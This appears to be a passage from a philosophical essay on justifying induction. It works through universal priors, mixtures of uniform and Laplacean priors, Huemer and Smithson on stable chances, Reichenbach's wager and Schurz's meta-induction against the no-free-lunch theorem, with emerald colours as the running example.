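Under the uniform prior, a million greens in a row have a probability of 2^−1,000,000, or about 10^−301,030. If a program of 100 bits prints green forever, the universal prior gives the same run a probability of at least 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. The reasoner then loses at most 100 bits on the million emeralds, compared with a million bits under the uniform prior. This limit holds however long the greens continue, so her probability for the next green must approach 1. An alternating series also has a short program, and she can learn to continue it, which no exchangeable prior allows.

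Most sequences of a million colours have no such program. There are fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. On nearly all the others, she loses about a million bits with either prior.

*Simplicity and indifference* finds a principle of indifference in the universal prior. Hypotheses that specify the entire stream of data get equal probability if they are equally simple. "All green" and one particular jumble of colours are equally specific, but "all green" is much simpler, so the principle doesn't require them to be equally probable.

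But equal weights on the input bits matter very little. Sterkenburg describes a theorem that we get the same family of universal priors if we choose the input bits with a biased coin, or with any other computable distribution that gives no single infinite string a positive probability. Every prior in the family gives some weight to every computable pattern. He argues that this property guarantees good predictions in the long run, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds.

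### The choice of machine

How simple a sequence is depends on which universal computer we use. If one computer can imitate another after reading an instruction of c bits, the first gives every sequence at least 2^−c times the probability that the second gives it. Because c can be as large as we like, the choice of computer can completely change the predictions for any particular number of emeralds. Defenders of the universal prior often say that the choice hardly matters, since c stays fixed as the series gets longer, but a fixed c can still be large.

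Suppose we modify an ordinary universal computer so that if the first bit of its input is 0, it prints 99 greens and then blue for ever, and if the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as before. The modified computer is still universal, because every old program works with a 1 added at the front. After 99 greens, the new program for blue has a weight of 1/2. If the original computer gave 100 greens a probability of one in a thousand, the weight for another green is 1/2,000, so the reasoner predicts that the hundredth emerald will be blue with a probability of at least 0.999. If the emerald is green, the new program is ruled out and the two computers give the same predictions from then on.

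We could even choose a machine whose prior postpones all learning until after the first million emeralds. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result of Leike and Hutter that universal priors can take any form over sequences of a chosen finite length, so one of them could match the uniform prior up to that point.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to settle the choice of computer by giving it access to all the information the reasoner already has. A program is then short if she could easily specify it using what she knows. They prove that another predictor can do better than the resulting prior only to the extent that its code contains information she doesn't have about the data, up to a constant that depends on the computer. This is a good answer for someone who already knows a lot, but it doesn't help a completely ignorant reasoner, who has no information to provide and still has to choose a computer.

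### Why nobody can calculate the universal prior

To find the universal prior's probability for ten greens, we would have to know which programs ever print ten greens. No general procedure can distinguish programs that run for a very long time before printing anything from those that run forever without printing. We can run more programs for longer, and raise our estimate whenever another one prints ten greens. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and Sterkenburg points out that the next estimate of a prediction is not guaranteed to be better than the last.

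If we stop the calculation at some point, we get usable predictions, but they are no longer reliable for every computable pattern. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam first made against Carnap. For any prediction rule that a computer can follow, we can construct a series of emeralds by always choosing a colour to which the rule gives a probability of 1/2 or less. A computer can generate this series, so it follows a computable pattern, but the rule loses at least 1 bit on every emerald, which is no better than the uniform prior.

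Advising someone to approximate the universal prior as well as she can does not help much either. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable prediction rule, we can choose a universal computer and a limit on its calculations that make the rule count as an approximation. By that standard, even a reasoner who always gives green a probability of 1/2 is approximating the universal prior.

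## What a small weight on regularity costs and gains

A reasoner doesn't need a universal computer to escape the uniform prior. She can keep 99.9 per cent of her confidence in it and give the other 0.1 per cent to the Laplacean prior, which makes every count of greens equally probable. Her probability for a sequence s is then

M(s) = 0.999 × U(s) + 0.001 × L(s),

where U is the uniform prior and L the Laplacean. The mixture is itself a coherent prior.

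A run of i greens has probability 2^−i under U and 1/(i + 1) under L. After such a run, the odds in favour of the Laplacean part are therefore 2^i to 999(i + 1). They start at 1 to 999, and after the first few emeralds, each further green nearly doubles them.

| Greens seen, no blues | Weight on the Laplacean part | Next green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.536 |
| 14 | 0.52 | 0.729 |
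| 17 | 0.88 | 0.893 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.946 |
| 30 | 0.99997 | 0.969 |

Giving regularity this small weight adds at most −log2 0.999, or about 0.0014 bits, to her total log loss, however long the series is, because M(s) is never less than 0.999 times U(s). If 100 emeralds are all green, the log loss is 100 bits for the uniform prior, about 6.7 for the Laplacean prior and 16.6 for the mixture. The mixture loses about 10 bits more than the Laplacean prior because it gives that prior a weight of only one in a thousand. If 80 of the 100 are green, in any order, the mixture loses 85.5 bits, compared with 100 for the uniform prior.

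An even smaller weight on regularity also works. If it starts at one in a million, the two parts have equal weight after about 25 greens, and if it starts at one in a billion, after about 35.

Someone who already holds the uniform prior will still refuse the mixture, because she expects it to increase her loss by about 0.0008 bits over 100 emeralds. An ignorant person who hasn't yet chosen a prior can't appeal to that calculation. Her best remaining argument for the uniform prior is that it minimises the worst-case loss, but the mixture's worst case is only 0.0014 bits higher, and the mixture could reduce her loss by 83 bits. If she still refuses it, she is treating the worst case as all that matters.

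### Huemer's argument without stable chances

Huemer's derivation of the rule of succession assumed that every emerald has the same chance of being green. A sceptic can ask why the chance should be the same for all of them. Huemer's answer, as Smithson sets it out, is in effect the mixture.

Let S be the hypothesis that the chance is stable, and let s be its prior probability. If S is true, a run of i greens has probability 1/(i + 1). If S is false, Huemer grants the sceptic "the most pessimistic, skeptical assumption", that earlier emeralds are irrelevant to later ones, so the run has probability 2^−i. The probability that the next emerald is green is the probability of i + 1 greens divided by the probability of i greens:

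P(next green | i greens) = [s/(i + 2) + (1 − s)/2^(i+1)] / [s/(i + 1) + (1 − s)/2^i].

Multiplying out gives Huemer's formula:

P(next green | i greens) = [(i + 1)/(i + 2)] × [(1 − s)(i + 2) + s·2^(i+1)] / [(1 − s)(2i + 2) + s·2^(i+1)].

With s = 0.001 and i = 20, this gives the 0.946 in the table. For any s above zero, the terms with 2^(i+1) dominate as i grows, so the second fraction approaches 1, and so does the prediction. Huemer therefore doesn't need to derive s from indifference or persuade the sceptic that stable chances are likely. The sceptic only has to admit that they are possible and give that possibility some weight.

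### A regularity that stops at the next emerald

Smithson replies that no sensible sceptic would accept Huemer's version of the sceptical view, on which the greens already seen were immensely improbable. A sensible sceptic accepts that nature has been regular so far and asks why it should stay regular.

He therefore offers her a different list of hypotheses. Suppose she has seen 20 greens and is about to see the 21st emerald. One hypothesis is Huemer's, that the chance of green is stable, with weight s. Another, with weight t, is that the chance was stable for the first 20 emeralds and is zero from the 21st onwards. The remaining 1 − s − t covers everything else, and there Smithson keeps Huemer's pessimistic assumption. In general, with the switch coming straight after the i greens she has seen,

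P(next green | i greens) = [(i + 1)/(i + 2)] × [(1 − s − t)(i + 2) + s·2^(i+1)] / [(1 − s − t)(2i + 2) + (s + t)·2^(i+1)].

The stable and switching hypotheses give the same probability, 1/21, to the 20 greens, so observing them can't separate the two. If s and t are both 0.001, each ends up with a weight of about 0.495, and the other 0.01 stays with the pessimistic remainder. The stable hypothesis gives the next green a probability of 21/22 and the switching hypothesis gives it zero, so the prediction is

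0.495 × 21/22 + 0.495 × 0 + 0.01 × 1/2 ≈ 0.48.

If the switch is always placed at the next emerald, then as the run gets longer the prediction approaches s/(s + t), which is 1/2 when the weights are equal.

Smithson's sceptic has abandoned the uniform prior too. After 14 greens she gave the next emerald a 0.80 probability of being green, and after 19 she gave it 0.94. She has lost 13.3 bits on the 20 greens, where the uniform prior loses 20. She also suspects a switch only at the 21st emerald. If that one is green, the switching hypothesis is refuted and she gives the 22nd a 0.95 probability of being green. To keep doubting, she would need another switching hypothesis for every later emerald, each with the same weight as the stable one, and no prior can give the same positive weight to infinitely many hypotheses.

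She could do it for a finite list, but then she would no longer be sceptical about the next emerald. Suppose she divides 0.1 per cent equally between the stable hypothesis and 100 switching hypotheses, one for each emerald from the 2nd to the 101st. After 20 greens, 82 of the 101 hypotheses remain, and only one of them puts the switch at the next emerald. Her probability for another green is 0.93. The switching example leads to scepticism only if she singles out the emerald she is about to see.

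Smithson has a more general argument that avoids this weakness. He proposes, on behalf of the believer in indifference, a "symmetry constraint" that allows equal weight only for the most specific hypotheses at a given level of explanation, or for groups that contain equally many of them. The constraint forbids giving 1/2 to "the card is the three of clubs" and 1/2 to the other 51 cards together. The most specific probabilistic laws state a chance of green for every moment, and the chances at different moments can differ in any way. Whatever a law implies about the past, half of its possible continuations put the next chance above 1/2 and half put it below.

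If each emerald in a series has its own chance, and belief is spread evenly over every possible list of chances, each emerald has an average chance of 1/2 and observing one gives no information about the others. This is the uniform prior over colours again. Lists in which all the chances are equal have zero total weight, just as the diagonal of a cube has no volume, so Huemer's s would be zero and the mixture would never learn.

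This argument threatens Huemer more than the switching example does, because it removes the weight on stable chances instead of adding a rival to them. But he can reject the constraint. A law with one unchanging chance seems to be a different kind of hypothesis from a law on which the chances change for no reason, and treating the two alike already assumes that sameness over time deserves no special weight. Smithson grants that the inductivist need not adopt the constraint, but adds that if she rejects it, she still has to explain why her division into "stable" and "not stable" is better than the sceptic's.

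### What kinds of law there are

Smithson's other objection applies to anyone who uses indifference to set starting probabilities, including a sceptic. Huemer allows that laws might be deterministic, probabilistic or Humean, where Humean laws only summarise what happens, and gives each kind a probability of 1/3. But we could first divide laws into Humean and non-Humean, giving each 1/2, and then split the non-Humean half equally, so that deterministic and probabilistic laws get 1/4 each. Huemer's rule about explanation doesn't favour either division, because both are at the same explanatory level.

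The symmetry constraint doesn't help either. The most specific probabilistic hypotheses assign each moment a number between 0 and 1, while the most specific deterministic and Humean hypotheses assign only 0 or 1, since green either happens or doesn't. On the measure Smithson uses, those two points have zero length compared with the whole interval, so spreading belief evenly over all these hypotheses gives probabilistic laws a probability of 1 and the others 0. Smithson thinks this "is no way to settle a dispute over the nature of laws". He concludes that indifference needs hypotheses that differ along one uniformly varying parameter, and he finds no such division among kinds of law.

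The objection weakens the case for indifference more than the case for the mixture. Reducing the weight on a stable chance from 1/3 to 1/4 increases a reasoner's total loss by at most 0.4 bits over any series, so she doesn't need to settle the exact weight as long as it is above zero. But if she picks a small weight for that reason, she can no longer claim that it follows from her ignorance.

### Reichenbach's wager

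The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction without claiming that regular sequences are probable. Suppose we want to find the limit, if there is one, that the share of greens approaches in an endless series. Reichenbach's rule is to estimate it by the share observed so far. If there is a limit, then by definition the observed share eventually comes within any given margin of it and stays there. If there is no limit, no method can find it. So induction succeeds if any method does, and we lose nothing by using it.

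A reasoner with the uniform prior always answers 1/2, so she succeeds only if the limit is 1/2, whereas Reichenbach's rule succeeds whatever the limit is. She is certain that the limit is 1/2, so she expects both methods to work. Anyone without that certainty has a reason to prefer Reichenbach's rule.

But the argument supports far too many rules. One of them adds 1,000 imaginary greens to the g greens seen in n emeralds and estimates (g + 1,000)/(n + 1,000). Its estimates converge to the limit in every series that has one, yet after 20 blues and no greens its estimate for green is still 0.98. Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to prefer either rule over the other, or to expect any particular colour for the next emerald.

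It also leaves out people who might succeed at something else, such as a soothsayer who correctly predicts every colour in a series whose share of greens never settles. Reichenbach answered that an inductivist could notice the soothsayer's record and start to rely on her.

### Following whoever has done best

Relying on good records leads to much stronger results. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, defends "meta-induction", in which a forecaster bases her predictions on the past success of other methods she can access. The simplest version copies whichever method has done best so far, which can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts green, another always predicts blue, and the forecaster copies the green method when their records are tied. If the emeralds alternate between blue and green, starting with blue, she predicts green before each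 blue emerald and blue before each green one, so she is wrong every time even though each method is right half the time.

She does better to average the methods' predictions and give more weight to those with better records. Let green count as 1 and blue as 0, and let the loss on each emerald be the distance between the forecast and the colour. In one version, a method that has lost a total of K so far gets a weight proportional to e^(−ηK), where η controls how fast the weights respond. With m methods and n emeralds, setting η to √(8 ln m / n) guarantees that her total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most

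√((n/2) ln m).

With two methods, her shortfall is at most 5.9 over 100 emeralds and 58.9 over 10,000, so the shortfall per emerald shrinks towards zero. This guarantee holds for every sequence, including one that an opponent chooses in order to defeat her.

The mixture of the uniform and Laplacean priors is related to this method, with log loss as the penalty. On every sequence, its total loss is at most 0.0014 bits more than the uniform prior's and at most 10 bits more than the Laplacean prior's.

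Schurz uses the guarantee to justify ordinary induction in two steps. First, mathematics alone shows that following methods with good track records is a sound policy in any world. Second, inductive methods have so far predicted much better than the alternatives in our world, so under this policy we should now use them. The second step relies on experience, but he denies that it is circular, because the first step has already justified learning from track records without using induction.

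### How the guarantee fits with the tie

These results appear to contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that all methods tie under the uniform prior. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022) aims to resolve the conflict. With the loss used here, the methods tie because a forecast of p loses 1 − p if the emerald is green and p if it is blue, which averages 1/2 for every p. The table gives total losses over 100 emeralds for the methods just described.

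| Series | Always 1/2 | Always green | Always blue | Copy the best | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All green | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Blue, green, blue, green … | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 52.9 |
| Average over all sequences | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The tie is in the bottom row, while the guarantee compares a method with its competitors in each row separately. Both can hold because different methods are best on different sequences. If we choose the better of "always green" and "always blue" for each sequence in hindsight, the average loss is about 46. The weighted average loses about 4 more, which is within the guaranteed 5.9. When every emerald is green, the weighted average loses nearly 47 less than "always 1/2", but small extra losses on many mixed sequences offset this saving.

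Schurz points out that, over an endless series, the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which meta-induction beats the methods it dominates. There are uncountably many such sequences, and he argues that we shouldn't exclude them from the start, because they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has any chance. The uniform reasoner can answer that she didn't deliberately exclude any sequences and only weighed them all equally. But Schurz's guarantee doesn't require her to change those weights. Over a long series, she can follow methods with good records and lose almost nothing per emerald by doing so, whatever the colours turn out to be. For short series, he argues that the small regret is worth accepting because meta-induction does very well in regular worlds and avoids heavy losses in hostile ones.

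According to Schurz, Wolpert replied that the tie doesn't depend on a uniform prior, because it reappears if we average over all possible priors. Schurz says this average is a uniform prior one level up. He is right, but his illustration doesn't show it. He averages over every value of a single fixed chance and finds that the next event has a probability of 1/2. But the probability of two such events in a row is then 1/3, not the 1/4 that the uniform prior gives, so this average is the Laplacean prior, which learns. Only averaging over all priors on whole sequences gives the uniform prior.

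Schurz accepts Wolpert's point about anti-cross-validation, that for every prior under which a forecaster does well by following methods with good records, there is another under which a forecaster does equally well by following methods with bad records. But he replies that if the first forecaster can see the second's predictions, she can treat the second as one more method and follow it whenever it does better.

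### The choice that remains

That reply makes the forecaster's success depend on which methods she can consult. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of methods. With a million methods, the guaranteed maximum shortfall over 100 emeralds rises from 5.9 to 26.3. With one method for each of the 2^100 sequences, it is 58.9. One of those methods must have a perfect record, so the guarantee is only that she will lose at most 58.9, whereas she would lose 50 by always saying 1/2.

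Even with only two methods in the pool, the forecaster may have no basis for choosing between them. Suppose one method always predicts green, and the other predicts green for the first 20 emeralds and blue after that. After 20 green emeralds their records are identical, so if she weighted them equally at the start, she gives probability 1/2 to the 21st being green. This is the same tie as Smithson's, but between methods instead of hypotheses. The guarantee still holds, because she will soon learn which method is better, but it gives her no reason to expect the 21st emerald to be green.

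The small risk can't settle which regularity she should favour either. Suppose she keeps 99.9 per cent of the uniform prior and gives the other 0.1 per cent to the hypothesis that the chance of green is stable for 20 emeralds and then zero. She still risks at most 0.0014 extra bits. If 20 greens and then 80 blues follow, she loses about 14.4 bits instead of the 100 she would lose under the uniform prior. But after the 20 greens, she gives the next emerald a probability of 0.01 of being green. The calculation that supported a small weight on stable chances supports this prior equally well, so it shows that she can put a small weight on some regularity at little risk, but not which regularity to choose.

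She can divide the 0.1 per cent among many regularities. If she gives equal shares to a million patterns, each of which specifies every colour, and one of them is true, she loses at most about 30 bits, however long the series. But if each pattern on the list has a rival that matches it so far and then differs, equal shares again lead her to predict 1/2. She must give the rivals smaller shares if she is to expect the pattern to continue.

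One proposal is to give the switching hypotheses less weight because they are more complicated. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's universal prior as a way out of the no-free-lunch theorem. This approach assumes only that the environment has some structure, of whatever kind, and then applies Occam's razor. A program that prints green forever doesn't have to specify where to stop. Suppose that naming the 21st emerald takes five extra bits, so the switching hypothesis gets 1/32 of the weight of the stable one. If the stable hypothesis has a weight of 0.001, the probability of another green after 20 greens is then 0.92 instead of 0.48. But the number of extra bits depends on the choice of computer, and on some computers the switching program is shorter.

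An ignorant reasoner can give regularity a weight of only one in a thousand, or one in a billion, and raise it as she observes green emeralds. She still has to decide that "green" should get more of that initial weight than "green until now". In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, Huemer accepts that a choice of this kind has to come from outside experience. He holds that all empirical reasoning needs background attitudes that observation, logic and the analysis of concepts can't justify. This is close to Howson's reading of Hume.
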